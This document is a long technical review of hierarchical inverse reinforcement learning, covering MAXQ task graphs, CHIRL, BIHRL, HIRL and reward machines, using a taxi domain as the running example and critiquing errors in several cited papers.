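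People had to correct the reward machines in three of the seven sets of tasks that the paper lists:

- In one puzzle, the model forgot that the agent might drop the key after picking it up. The reward machine would then stay in the stage for opening the door even though the agent no longer had the key.
- In another, it gave too few intermediate rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms.
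- In robot tasks, the rewards encouraged the robot to grasp an object and then leave it where it was. A person adjusted the sizes of the rewards but kept the stages.

Dietterich's Put subtask avoids the first error because its termination predicate tests whether the passenger is in the taxi now. A reward machine records that the agent has picked up the key, so it needs an explicit transition back if the agent drops it. But if every pickup earns a reward, the agent could then drop the key and pick it up forever. In the corrected version, a pickup earns 0.1 and a drop loses 0.1. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that the best policy for the original task remains the best if no such loop gains reward and the final reward is large enough. With discounting, the two amounts don't quite cancel, because the drop comes later and is discounted more.

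GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. In a comparison of open models on 1,000 tasks, larger models wrote correct reward machines and code more often, although another language model graded their answers.

A second approach is to test whole proposals by training on them. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, ask a language model for several ways to divide a task, train an agent on each and keep the one with the highest average return. In a puzzle with a key and a door, the best division had three subgoals: pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal. Adding separate subgoals for walking to the key and to the door slowed learning. This method can reject a bad division without anyone finding the mistake in it, but every candidate requires a training run.

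At each step, their system uses a model that compares images with text to pick the subgoal that best matches the current image. It has no explicit termination predicates, so a subgoal ends when another one matches better. Training on the candidates tests the list of subgoals, but if the model picks the wrong subgoal during learning, the agent would still be rewarded for the wrong stage.

Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025), in *SCOPE*, measured what happens when the subgoals are wrong. Their agent plays a text game in which it must gather materials and craft items in the right order. A language model reads 50 example games and, without testing its code in the game, writes one function that divides a game into subgoals and another that checks whether the agent has reached a subgoal. A "manager" then learns to choose subgoals and an "employee" learns to reach them, using a large set of imperfect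 example games and further practice in a learned model of the game.

Some of the model's subgoals are odd. For a trapdoor that takes six planks, the first subgoal is to have one log, but a log makes only four planks. The subgoal ends too early, though the employee can still fetch another log while working on the next one. Such flaws had little effect on how often the agent crafted the final item:

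| Subgoals | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 58% |
| Written by the language model | 56% |
| None | 28% |
| Written by hand, in a fixed sequence with no manager | 24% |
| Language model's, with a quarter of item names swapped | 9% |
| Language model's, with all item names swapped | 2% |

Subgoals that named the wrong items were much worse than no subgoals. Even correct subgoals did not help when given in a fixed sequence, because the agent could not recover if the employee missed one. With training, the manager learned to pick subgoals that the employee could reach. Lu and colleagues swapped the item names without changing the termination test, so the experiment shows the effect of wrong subgoals but not of a faulty termination test.

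Language models can also propose precondition graphs. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model's graph for the survival game Crafter matched the game's actual dependencies. An agent can correct such a graph from experience. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025), an agent stores the assumed requirements for each item and revises them when its attempts succeed or fail, instead of asking the language model to correct itself.

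## Inferring rewards with a task graph supplied

An observer who has a task graph for someone else's task can use it to infer what that person is trying to achieve. For example, on the ten-action trip from the square below Red, with a passenger going to Blue, an observer without a graph has to explain all ten actions with one reward function over 500 states. Dietterich's graph divides the trip into a drive to Red, a Pickup, a drive to Blue and a Putdown, so the observer can consider the purpose of each part separately.

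Dividing the task also pools evidence from different trips. In Dietterich's version of the task, 100 trips include only about six for any one combination of waiting place and destination. But they include about 43 drives to Red, 24 to fetch a passenger and 19 to deliver one, and all of them are evidence about the same subtask. Inference should also take less computation, because the observer has to solve an MDP for every candidate reward, and the MDP for a drive needs only the taxi's 25 possible squares as states.

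All this depends on knowing which subtask was running at each step. In the taxi task, this can usually be inferred from the state. In other tasks, someone may have to label the demonstrations or collect them in a form that already contains the labels.

### Advice at two levels

*Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion* (Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, 2007) uses a hierarchy to teach a four-legged robot, LittleDog, to cross rough terrain. A high-level planner chooses a path for the robot's body, and a low-level planner chooses footsteps that follow it. Even an expert would struggle to demonstrate a complete set of good footsteps across the terrain, so the method accepts separate advice at each level.

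The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the features $\phi$ describe things like the slope and roughness of the ground under the feet. The weights $w$ are unknown. A high-level state $s_h$ covers $N(s_h)$ low-level states, and its reward is their average:

$$R(s_h) = \frac{1}{N(s_h)} \sum_{s \in s_h} w \cdot \phi(s)$$

The same weights therefore determine the reward at both levels, and both kinds of advice help to find them. When the expert demonstrates a body path, its total reward has to beat that of every other path by a margin of 1. When the expert corrects a single footstep, the reward of the right foothold has to beat that of every other foothold within reach by the same margin. The program looks for small weights that meet these requirements, with a penalty for each shortfall so that it can tolerate some bad advice:

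$$\min_{w,\xi,\eta}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C_\ell \sum_j \xi_j + C_h \sum_i \eta_i$$

Here $\xi_j$ is the shortfall for footstep correction $j$, $\eta_i$ is the shortfall for path demonstration $i$, and the constants $C_\ell$ and $C_h$ set how much each kind matters. There are too many alternative paths to list, so the program starts with none. It repeatedly finds the best path under its current weights and adds that path to the requirements if it violates them, stopping when nothing is violated. Each round requires solving only the small high-level problem, because a footstep correction compares immediate rewards and involves no planning.

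Kolter and colleagues gave the robot one path demonstration and 20 footstep corrections on an easy terrain, which took about ten minutes. The robot then crossed a much harder terrain in 35 seconds. It took a roundabout route lasting 46 seconds when it had learned from the footstep corrections alone, and it fell over when it had learned from the path alone or not at all. The researchers had earlier spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand without getting significantly better results.

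In a simulated building of 100 rooms, the hierarchical method did better than flat apprenticeship learning when there were few demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the flat method did better, because the hierarchical planner first picks a sequence of rooms and can miss the best route. MAXQ showed the same pattern in the noisy taxi problem.

Averaging is a rough way to connect the levels. If 99 squares of a room each have a reward of −1 and one square has a reward of −101, the average is −2, even though a robot can walk around the bad square. Kolter and colleagues suggest that the maximum or minimum reward might suit some tasks better, but the average keeps the high-level reward linear in $w$.

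### Earlier uses of task knowledge

Gao, Hsu and Lee (2022), in *Context-Hierarchy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present CHIRL, a method that infers rewards using a MAXQ task graph. They believe it is the first IRL work to explicitly use prior knowledge about hierarchical tasks with causal dependencies. They don't cite Kolter and colleagues, who had supplied a hierarchy by hand 15 years earlier. But the two levels of Kolter and colleagues' LittleDog controller represent the same walk in coarse and fine detail, so they contain no dependency like the one that makes Get come before Put.

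Others had also supplied dependencies. In *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* (2017), the observer receives demonstrations and a formula in temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events. Such a formula can require an agent to pass through both green squares before it goes to the yellow one. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) extends the approach to agents that cannot see the full state, and requires the learned policy to satisfy the formula with at least a chosen probability. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) already listed the use of temporal logic to guide IRL as previous work.

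A formula of this kind does not divide a task into subtasks that several parent tasks can share, or specify which variables each subtask may ignore. CHIRL's claim is therefore too broad as worded, but it is more plausible if limited to fitting separate rewards to the subtasks of a MAXQ graph.

### Reusing subtask values when the reward changes

Testing many candidate rewards would take less computation if the observer could reuse work from one candidate to the next. *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues, 2008) shows how a task graph makes such reuse possible in ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper considers an agent whose reward is again a weighted sum of features. The weights change, but the features and the agent's surroundings stay the same.

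Each subtask stores the expected total of each feature instead of a single value. In the taxi problem, the features could be the number of legal actions, illegal actions and deliveries, with weights of −1, −10 and 20. From the square below Red, the best trip has totals of (10, 0, 1), so its value is −10 + 0 + 20 = 10. The same totals give the trip's value under other weights without any new planning. It is 190 if the delivery weight rises to 200, or 0 if the delivery weight stays at 20 and the legal-action weight changes to −2.

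The totals obey a vector version of the MAXQ split. For subtask $i$ with best child $a$,

$$\vec{V}(i,s) = \vec{V}(a,s) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\vec{V}(i,s')$$

The second term is an undiscounted completion function, which the program computes from a learned model of where each child ends.

These totals are specific to one policy, and new weights may make another policy better, so the agent stores the policies it learns. When the weights change, it picks the stored policy with the highest average reward under the new weights and improves it from there. It stores the result only if the improvement exceeds a threshold, and for any subtask whose totals have barely changed, it keeps a reference to the old version. Because the task never ends, the agent maximises average reward per time step. Each subtask also stores its expected duration, because the agent could have used that time to earn reward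 elsewhere.

An earlier, shorter paper by Mehta and colleagues with the same title tests this in a simple strategy game. A peasant gathers gold and wood and fights off enemies, with random weights on the three goals. After learning under one set of weights, the hierarchical agent adapted very quickly to another, partly because the weights didn't affect navigation and it could reuse its Goto subtask unchanged. A flat agent did worse with one stored policy than with none, since it had to unlearn values for the whole task, but it improved after it had encountered more sets of weights. Part of the benefit for both agents came from reusing their models of the environment. The 2008 version reports significant transfer without a hierarchy and more with one.

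The agent knows its reward weights, so this isn't IRL. An observer could use the same store to score candidate weights, although Mehta and colleagues did not try this. It would save the most work when the candidates differ only near the top of the graph, such as in the reward for a delivery.

### How CHIRL represents a reward

CHIRL requires a context label for every step of a demonstration. The context can be the current subtask or another condition, such as whether traffic drives on the left or the right. CHIRL splits the demonstrations into pieces that each have a single label, then infers a reward for each context.

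The contexts form a directed acyclic graph with a small neural network, or module, at each node. Gao and colleagues give the example of a car at a junction. One node represents the traffic rule (drive on the left or the right) and the next represents the driver's intention (go straight, turn left or turn right). To compute the reward for turning right in left-hand traffic, the program passes a description of the state through the root module, then the traffic-rule module with its "left" parameters, then the intention module with its "turn right" parameters. A final module outputs the reward. For a path of modules $f_0$ to $f_N$ and state features $f$,

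$$R_\kappa(f) = f_N(\dots f_1(f_0(f)) \dots)$$

where $\kappa$ is the context. There are six contexts here but only five sets of parameters for the rule and the intention. Every right turn adjusts the "turn right" parameters, whichever side of the road the traffic uses.

The saving grows with the number of contexts. Gao and colleagues imagine four context variables, A, B, C and D, with 20, 30, 10 and 20 values, which makes 120,000 combinations. They calculate the number of parameter sets that CHIRL needs as

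$$|A| + |C| + (|A| + |B| + |C|)\,|D|$$

and print the answer as 1,250, but the formula gives 20 + 10 + 60 × 20 = 1,230. Elsewhere they say that a module has one parameter set for each value of its variable, which would make only 80 for the four variables. Either way, CHIRL needs about a hundredth as many as a separate reward for every combination, or fewer.

### How CHIRL learns from visits

CHIRL uses a form of maximum entropy IRL. It assumes that the demonstrator chooses action $a$ with probability $\exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$, where

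$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

This is the agent that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch analysed, which earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The program looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the demonstrations most likely, with two penalties that discourage large parameters. The slope of its loss function is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = (\mu_R - \mu_D)\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{sgn}(\theta) + \lambda_2\,\theta$$

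Here $\mu_D$ is the number of times the demonstrations visit each state, and $\mu_R$ is the number of visits the current reward would lead to. If the demonstrated drives to Red pass through a square ten times, but the current reward would lead to only six visits, the difference is −4, so the program raises the reward there. Apart from the effect of the penalties, the program stops changing the reward when the predicted visits match the demonstrated ones.

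The full algorithm works as follows:

1. For each context, count the visits to each state in the demonstrations and work out the distribution of starting states.
2. Pick a context and build its reward from the modules on its path.
3. Solve the MDP for that context by value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update until the values settle.
4. Compute how often the resulting policy would visit each state, beginning from the demonstrations' starting states.
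5. Use the difference in visits to adjust the modules, then return to step 2.

The printed listing has a mistake in step 4. It sets the expected visits to a state from the visits to the states that come after it, so the counts flow backwards. It also leaves out the discount factor and adds the starting states only once. The visits should instead satisfy

$$\mu_R(s') = \nu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \mu_R(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)$$

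where $\nu$ is the distribution of starting states. The derivation in the appendix is consistent with this version.

### What the taxi version takes from MAXQ

For the taxi, Gao and colleagues use three leaf subtasks, which are the small MDPs that they call leaf nodes:

| Leaf subtask | Variables it keeps | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get | taxi's square, passenger's location | 125 | four drives, Pickup |
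| Put | taxi's square, destination | 100 | four drives, Putdown |
| Nav | taxi's square | 25 | four moves |

The leaf subtasks have 325 states in total, counting all four versions of Nav, while the flat MDP has 500. Computation falls by more than the number of states does, because Get treats a whole drive as one action. Value iteration in Get only has to propagate value back across two decisions, a drive and a Pickup.

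CHIRL takes the division into subtasks from MAXQ, along with the shared Nav subtask and the practice of dropping irrelevant state variables. It also runs the learned policies by call and return. But its algorithm has no completion function. In MAXQ, Get's reward for calling Navigate(Red) is the value of the drive. CHIRL doesn't pass that value from Nav to Get, and nothing makes the rewards it infers for the two subtasks add up to a reward for the whole trip.

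Get and Put also ignore how long a drive takes. A call to Nav(Red) moves the taxi from any square to Red in one step, and the demonstration records only where the drive started and ended. This doesn't matter when there is one passenger, since Get has only one useful place to go. But suppose a driver can choose between two passengers who pay the same, and one is two moves away while the other is eight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, MAXQ would discount what follows the short drive by 0.81 and what follows the long one by 0.43. CHIRL would treat the two drives as equally long. If the nearer passenger is always at Red, the observer will infer that the driver likes Red. If the nearer passenger's location varies, the driver's choices will look partly random.

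The appendix describes these one-step drives in a formula it calls the "termination predicate" of Get, but the formula gives the state that follows each action, so it is a transition function. A termination predicate for Get would test whether the passenger is in the taxi. The formula for Put is also inconsistent, because its states record the destination but the result of a Putdown has the passenger's location in the same position.

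CHIRL's rewards also depend only on the state that the taxi reaches. An illegal Pickup and driving into a wall both leave the taxi where it is, so the inferred reward cannot penalise the first by 10 and the second by 1. It can still lead to the right behaviour if staying put is unattractive enough.

### Results on the taxi and on driving

Gao and colleagues compared CHIRL with three other methods: the original maximum entropy IRL; DeepIRL, which uses a single neural network for the reward; and a modified version of HIRL, which Krishnan, Garg and colleagues designed in 2016 to find subtasks in unlabeled demonstrations. All the methods received the context labels as input. They measured the value lost, under the true reward, by following a policy based on the inferred reward instead of the best policy.

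In a simple test of driving to one of four landmarks, CHIRL and HIRL performed about equally well and better than the other methods. This task has only one context variable, so the two methods' reward functions are almost the same. At the simulated junction, CHIRL recovered the true reward closely. DeepIRL learned which side of the road to use but confused going straight with turning.

CHIRL had its largest advantage on the taxi task, where it lost less value than the other methods and trained faster than DeepIRL and HIRL. In this version of the task, moves succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise slipped to one side or the other.

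In the taxi domain, CHIRL still learned good rewards when it had to solve the full 500-state MDP for every subtask, but it took longer, so state abstraction saved time without improving the reward. On a 20-by-20 taxi grid, where the flat MDP has 8,000 states and Nav has 400, the gap in training time between CHIRL and HIRL widened, and DeepIRL no longer found a good reward.

The evidence that sharing data helps is less direct. HIRL learns the reward for each context almost independently, and it needed more demonstrations than CHIRL, which learned good rewards from 64 or more. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to sharing, but the two methods may differ in other ways. Switching off sharing within CHIRL would have been a cleaner test. Gao and colleagues also name shared subtasks as a separate source of improvement, but they don't test it on its own.

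The largest experiment used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The program received an image of the car's surroundings from above and produced a map of the reward at each point. The true reward was unknown, so Gao and colleagues measured how far the predicted routes were from the demonstrated ones:

| Method | Distance on full routes (metres) | Distance at intersections (metres) |
|---|---|---|
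| DeepIRL | 0.713 | 2.248 |
| HIRL | 0.542 | 0.434 |
| CHIRL | 0.440 | 0.234 |

CHIRL also assigned the demonstrations a higher likelihood than the other methods did. Its advantage over DeepIRL was greatest at intersections, where the right behaviour depends most on where the driver intends to go.

This supports sharing a reward network across contexts, but it provides little evidence about MAXQ. The CARLA contexts are traffic rules and intentions, such as driving on the left and turning right, not subtasks that call one another. The junction and landmark tests don't use such subtasks either. Only the taxi test uses a MAXQ graph, which was correct and small enough to draw from memory. Gao and colleagues report no test in which the graph or the labels were wrong.

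### Later methods that start from known subtasks

In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022), a person writes the stages and transition rules of a reward machine but leaves the rewards as unknown symbols. A program then infers the most likely values from a few expert demonstrations, choosing ones that distinguish the expert's behaviour from other behaviour. This automates the kind of adjustment a person made by hand in the ARM-FM robot tasks. The inferred machines made learning much more efficient and also worked in other configurations of the environment.

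A demonstrator can supply the labels by choosing subtasks. In *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025), people play capture-the-flag by selecting ready-made options such as "attack" and "defend" instead of steering directly. The program learns to imitate these choices, then replays the game with increasing randomness in them. It assumes that more randomness makes play worse, and looks for a reward that ranks the games accordingly. It discards any pair of games whose ranking contradicts the score or the result.

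The method suits demonstrators who play badly because it can infer what they were trying to do from how their play gets worse. Crowley and colleagues found that it learned much better rewards than the leading earlier method, and they tested a resulting policy on robot boats in Boston. It uses the subtasks to make the demonstrations easier to learn from but, unlike CHIRL, infers one reward for the whole game.

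Robotics researchers have moved towards rewards computed from camera images. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that trains such a reward on demonstrations divided into subtasks, each with a text instruction. In simulation, prewritten code divided the demonstrations, but human annotators had to do this for real furniture assembly. The labels that CHIRL assumes are available can therefore take manual work to produce.

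Reward models based on visible progress can miss the order of subtasks. When a taxi is parked at the destination, the task looks almost finished, even if the driver never picked up the passenger. *RoboLongR* (2026) addresses this by training its reward model on the order of the stages and giving it a memory of what has happened so far. Dietterich's taxi task doesn't need that memory because its state records whether the passenger is on board.

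Language can replace the demonstrations. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) start with a fixed set of subtasks and use a language model to turn a person's instructions into two rewards. The low-level reward depends on the state, the action and the current subtask, and the high-level reward on the state, the previous subtask and the next one. They prove that such rewards can express strictly more than a flat reward. For example, a taxi company might want its drivers to refuel immediately after a delivery. A flat reward cannot express this unless the state records what the driver has just done. Agents trained with the two-level rewards completed their tasks and followed the instructions more closely than agents trained with flat ones.

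This result means that if people's wishes depend on the subtask, an observer who considers only flat rewards may not have the correct reward among the candidates. But letting the reward depend on the subtask adds many candidates, and too many already fit the behaviour.

None of these later methods uses a MAXQ graph. The most similar to CHIRL may be *GORDON* (2026), which trains a separate reward and policy for each subtask of a robot's task. However, it finds the subtasks itself, from changes over time in a reward that it first learns for the whole task. A practical reason to do without supplied subtasks is that most easily obtained demonstrations, especially videos, do not mark where one subtask ends and the next begins, as *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

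## Inferring rewards when the agent's subtasks are not observed

Most records of behaviour lack the subtask labels that CHIRL needs. An observer can usually tell the taxi's subtask from its state, but people's habits are harder to detect. A driver who goes three squares east may have chosen each move separately, or may have decided once to drive past the office. The observer should draw different conclusions about the driver's wishes in each case.

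The easiest solution is to record which subtask the agent chooses. The method in *SPLASH!* does this and therefore needed fewer demonstrations to reproduce people's overall strategy. When nobody has recorded the choices, the observer has to infer them.

*Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (2011), which Bui and colleagues first published in a journal in 2002, covers the case where the observer already knows every policy the agent might follow. As in MAXQ, a high-level policy selects a lower-level one, which runs until it stops. The observer must infer which policies are running at each level. This is tractable if the observer sees the true state at every step and knows exactly when each policy starts and ends. The second condition holds automatically when each policy is tied to a region of the state space, because leaving the region ends the policy. MAXQ's termination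 predicates help in a similar way, because an observer who knows the task graph can tell when any candidate subtask would have ended. According to the paper, the two conditions are too restrictive for most other hierarchies.

Inferring a reward is harder because the agent's policies depend on the reward, which the observer doesn't know.

### Summing over every plan that fits the moves

Cundy and Filan address this problem with Bayesian Inverse Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (BIHRL), which extends Bayesian IRL. Their agent has a set of options $\omega$, such as "go to Blue". The set also includes the single actions, which count as options that last one step. In state $s$, the agent picks option $o$ with probability

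$$\pi(o|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,o))}{\sum_{o' \in \omega} \exp(\beta\,Q(s,o'))}$$

and follows it until it ends. Here $Q$ is the version of the Q function that allows for the agent's own future mistakes, which is why longer options can be attractive. Suppose a taxi makes each move of a seven-move drive correctly 61% of the time, the figure from the earlier example with $\beta = 1$. It then has only a 3% chance of making all seven without an error. Calling an option takes a single choice. In the experiments, an option either follows a fixed route or makes its own choices with a higher $\beta$, like a well-practised skill. The agent may therefore choose a familiar option even if its route isn't the shortest.

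The observer sees a record of states and actions, $\mathcal{T}_a$, but not the sequence of options behind it. To find the likelihood of a candidate reward $\theta$, the observer adds up the probabilities of every option sequence $\mathcal{T}_{o,i}$ that could have produced the record:

$$P(\mathcal{T}_a|\theta) = \sum_i P(\mathcal{T}_a|\mathcal{T}_{o,i}) \prod_k \pi(o_{ik}|s_{ik})$$

The product is the probability that the agent chooses the options in sequence $i$. The first factor is the probability that those options, once chosen, produce exactly the recorded moves. Bayes' theorem combines the likelihood with a prior over rewards, as in ordinary Bayesian IRL.

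The number of terms in the sum grows exponentially. Suppose the taxi makes a seven-move drive to Blue, and the option "go to Blue" follows the same route. The driver may have called the option at the start, after any of the first six moves, or not at all, which makes eight possible sequences. Each further drive like this multiplies the number by eight, so ten drives have $8^{10}$ sequences, more than a billion. Cundy and Filan count $n^m$ sequences for a record that passes through $m$ landmarks, if an option can reach each landmark from $n$ states. Their algorithm lists them all. They considered discarding improbable sequences along the way, but this could discard the true one if the model of human behaviour is wrong.

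The observer doesn't actually need the full list when the options are known. Once an option ends, the next choice depends only on the current state, so all the sequences that reach the same point in the record can share a running total. Let $A_j$ be the total probability of reaching state $s_j$ of the record with an option having just ended there, starting from $A_0 = 1$. Then

$$A_j = \sum_{i<j} A_i \sum_{o} \pi(o|s_i)\, P(\text{moves from } s_i \text{ to } s_j\,|\,o)$$

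and the last total is the likelihood. A record of ten seven-move drives has 2,485 pairs of points to check for each option, instead of a billion sequences. The harder problem is that an observer rarely knows which options a person has.

BIHRL does not use a MAXQ graph. Its options don't call one another, so the observer only has to infer one hidden option at a time, not a whole stack. BIHRL also infers a single reward for the whole task, not one for each subtask.

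### A habitual detour

A constructed example shows why the hidden choice matters. A driver takes a habitual detour with a total penalty of 6 instead of a direct route with a total penalty of 4. The observer thinks there is a 50% chance that entering three of the detour's cells carries no penalty, which would reduce the detour's total to 3.

With $\beta = 1$, a driver who weighed both routes would take the detour with probability

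$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-4}} = 0.73 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-4}} = 0.12$$

depending on whether the cells are free. Seeing the detour therefore raises the probability of free cells to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86. A driver who considered only the detour would take it in either case, so the observer learns nothing. An observer who gives these two kinds of driver equal odds averages their probabilities:

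| What the observer assumes | Chance of detour, cells free | Chance of detour, cells not free | Probability of free cells after the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver weighed both routes | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| The driver considered only the detour | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Either, with equal odds | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The gap widens if the driver takes the detour on five trips in a row. The first observer becomes more than 99.9% sure that the cells are free. The third observer's probability falls to 0.55, because such consistent behaviour suggests a habit. A single trip by the direct route would rule out the possibility that the driver considers only the detour.

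BIHRL has no driver quite like that, because its drivers can always choose single moves. But a familiar detour can dominate in much the same way if a driver is likely to make mistakes when choosing the direct route move by move.

### Testing BIHRL on taxis and Wikipedia players

In their taxi experiment, Cundy and Filan gave the driver options that lead to squares near Red and Blue instead of the landmarks themselves. They compare this to a driver who knows the way to work, one square east of Blue, and so reaches Blue by driving to work and then going west. The observer had to infer which squares, up to five, were free to enter.

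When the observer knew the driver's options, BIHRL continued to assign high probability to the true reward as the number of observed trips increased to five. Flat Bayesian IRL assigned the true reward a probability closer and closer to zero, because it had to explain every habitual detour as a preference for certain squares.

In a second test, the observer knew only that the driver had at most three options, each leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. That allows 697 possible sets. The program searched through rewards and option sets together. At each step it proposed a small change to both, recomputed the values, and accepted the change with a probability that depended on how well the new pair explained the trips. After five trips, BIHRL gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with under 0.03 for flat inference. There were 68,406 possible sets of free squares, so 0.55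 is a strong result. (The paper's figure of 6.7 million rewards counts each set once for every order in which its squares can be listed.)

However, the test favoured BIHRL. The trips came from the same model that the observer used, the result of 0.55 assumes the correct $\beta$, and the prior covered only a small number of plausible options. Without such a prior, an option could be any policy. Even counting only deterministic policies, there are $6^{500}$ possible options for the taxi, or about $10^{389}$. (The paper's general formula swaps the base and exponent.) The driver could have any combination of these options.

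Cundy and Filan also applied BIHRL to people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. They modelled the player as receiving a reward of -1 per click and 20 for reaching the target. Each option was to navigate to one of the articles that appeared most often in the training games, such as "United States" or "Europe". They left out games in which players used the back button, because the model's state does not record earlier pages.

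The model fitted best with about 150 options and a $\beta$ of 0.4 for choosing among them, compared with 3.0 for the clicks within an option. In this model, players navigate reliably to well-known topics and rather erratically otherwise. The researchers then gave the program the first few clicks of a new game and used it to predict which of two articles, equally far from the current page, was the player's target. Random guessing would be right half the time. Flat inference averaged 62% accuracy, and adding the options raised this to 66%. That matched a method based on the similarity of the articles' text but fell short of the best method, which used hand-designed features. The improvement does not show that players plan around these 150 articles, since the researchers chose them by popularity.

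### Finding subgoals from changes in motion

In BIHRL, an option may be no more than a habit. Other methods assume that each part of a task has its own reward, and learn the parts and their rewards from the same demonstrations. One of these is HIRL, by Krishnan and colleagues, which looks for moments when the agent starts moving in a different way:

1. The program divides each demonstration into short windows and groups windows with similar motion. Wherever the group changes, it marks a transition.
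2. It groups transitions that occur in similar places and at similar times across the demonstrations. Each group becomes a subgoal, so the task is now a sequence of subgoals.
3. It adds one yes-or-no variable per subgoal to the state, to record progress. A variable switches to "yes" only if the agent has already reached the previous subgoal.
4. It runs maximum entropy IRL on the enlarged state, so the reward for being somewhere can depend on how far the task has progressed.

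With $k$ subgoals, the reward needs only $k$ extra features instead of a full history. In a simulated parking task, HIRL found two intermediate subgoals from five demonstrations: getting the car into position and turning it to the right angle before reversing. A Q-learning program trained on the resulting rewards parked successfully 93% of the time after 1,250 episodes, compared with 60% for a baseline. When the program couldn't observe the car's speed, HIRL reached 86% after 2,000 episodes, while the baseline stayed below 10%. Without the speed, some states look the same whether the car is pulling forward or backing in, even though they require different actions. The progress variables distinguish between them.

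Subgoals can also slow learning. Krishnan and colleagues built a maze with only one route to the goal, which ordinary IRL could already recover from the demonstrations. Adding subgoals made learning 60% slower.

HIRL would have trouble with the taxi problem because a change in motion doesn't always mark a new subtask. The drive from Red to Blue is a single subtask, but it turns twice, going south, then east, then south again. HIRL also looks for one sequence of subgoals that every demonstration follows, but passengers wait at different landmarks, so no single sequence of places fits every trip. A MAXQ graph handles the different landmarks with parameters, such as the target in Navigate(t).

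The same researchers later revised HIRL as SWIRL (sequential windowed inverse reinforcement learning). SWIRL can learn from states alone, which is useful when the demonstrations are videos that don't record the agent's actions. In that case, the reward for each segment depends on the distance to the next subgoal, with more weight on features that varied little during that segment of the demonstrations. SWIRL also drops any subgoal that does not appear in every demonstration. It found four segments, corresponding to reaching, grasping, lifting and tensioning, in 15 demonstrations of a person using a surgical robot to stretch a sheet of gauze.

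### Learning the order of the subgoals

Some tasks can be completed by reaching their subgoals in more than one order, which a single sequence of subgoals can't represent. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Memarian and colleagues, criticizes HIRL for this limitation and instead represents the task as a finite automaton, which is like a reward machine without the rewards.

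The observer knows the possible subgoals but not which sequences complete the task, so the program proposes a sequence in each query, a demonstrator carries it out, and the environment reports success or failure. The program uses the results to build the simplest automaton it can and to learn a reward that depends on both the state and the current stage. If a policy trained on this reward does not succeed often enough, the program looks for a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly and starts another round of queries.

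In the hardest of three navigation tests, a flying vehicle had to visit regions 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, and any other order meant failure. In new environments, the method succeeded 96% of the time. An IRL method without memory almost never succeeded, and one with a yes-or-no variable for each region succeeded 11% of the time.

The paper attributes the 11% to the repeated visit to region 0, but this can't be the whole explanation. The four variables distinguish every stage of a correct run, since all four are "yes" only when it is time to return to region 0. They would fail on a sequence such as 0, 1, 0, 2. After the first two visits, the variables for regions 0 and 1 are both "yes", and they stay that way after the return to region 0, so the vehicle could not tell whether to go to region 0 or region 2.

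This approach requires a cooperative demonstrator who is willing to try sequences that fail, and someone to specify in advance what counts as a subgoal. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes the need to specify subgoals. Its program infers the stages of a reward machine and the events that trigger them, without access to any rewards or labels.

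The method relies on the fact that an agent whose goal has changed may act differently in the same state, like the half-learned taxis heading for Green and Red in the earlier example. If an agent's choice probabilities in a state differ after two different histories, those histories must have led to different stages. The program collects such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to find an assignment of events and stages that separates every pair.

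Shehab and colleagues prove that if there are $|S|$ states and at most $u$ stages, histories of length $|S|u^2$ are enough, because longer ones can't rule out any further solutions. For a grid of 25 squares and three stages, that is 225 steps. There are enormously many possible histories of this length, so they also developed a version that adds steps only where these would be informative. The basic theory assumes that the observer knows the agent's exact choice probabilities after each history, but in practice these have to be estimated from repeated observations. The program can recover a machine that explains the behaviour, but other machines may explain it equally well. A Bayesian method that Topper and colleagues published in 2024 also infers reward machines from expert behaviour, though *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) points out that it does not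 guarantee a unique answer either.

### Learning hidden options with neural networks

Demonstrations may mix several tasks as well as several subtasks. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat both as hidden. Their method, MH-AIRL, uses one hidden code for the task, which stays fixed throughout a demonstration, and another for the option, which can change at every step. The options have no termination rule. Instead, a high-level policy selects an option at each step based on the state and the previous option, either keeping that option or switching to another.

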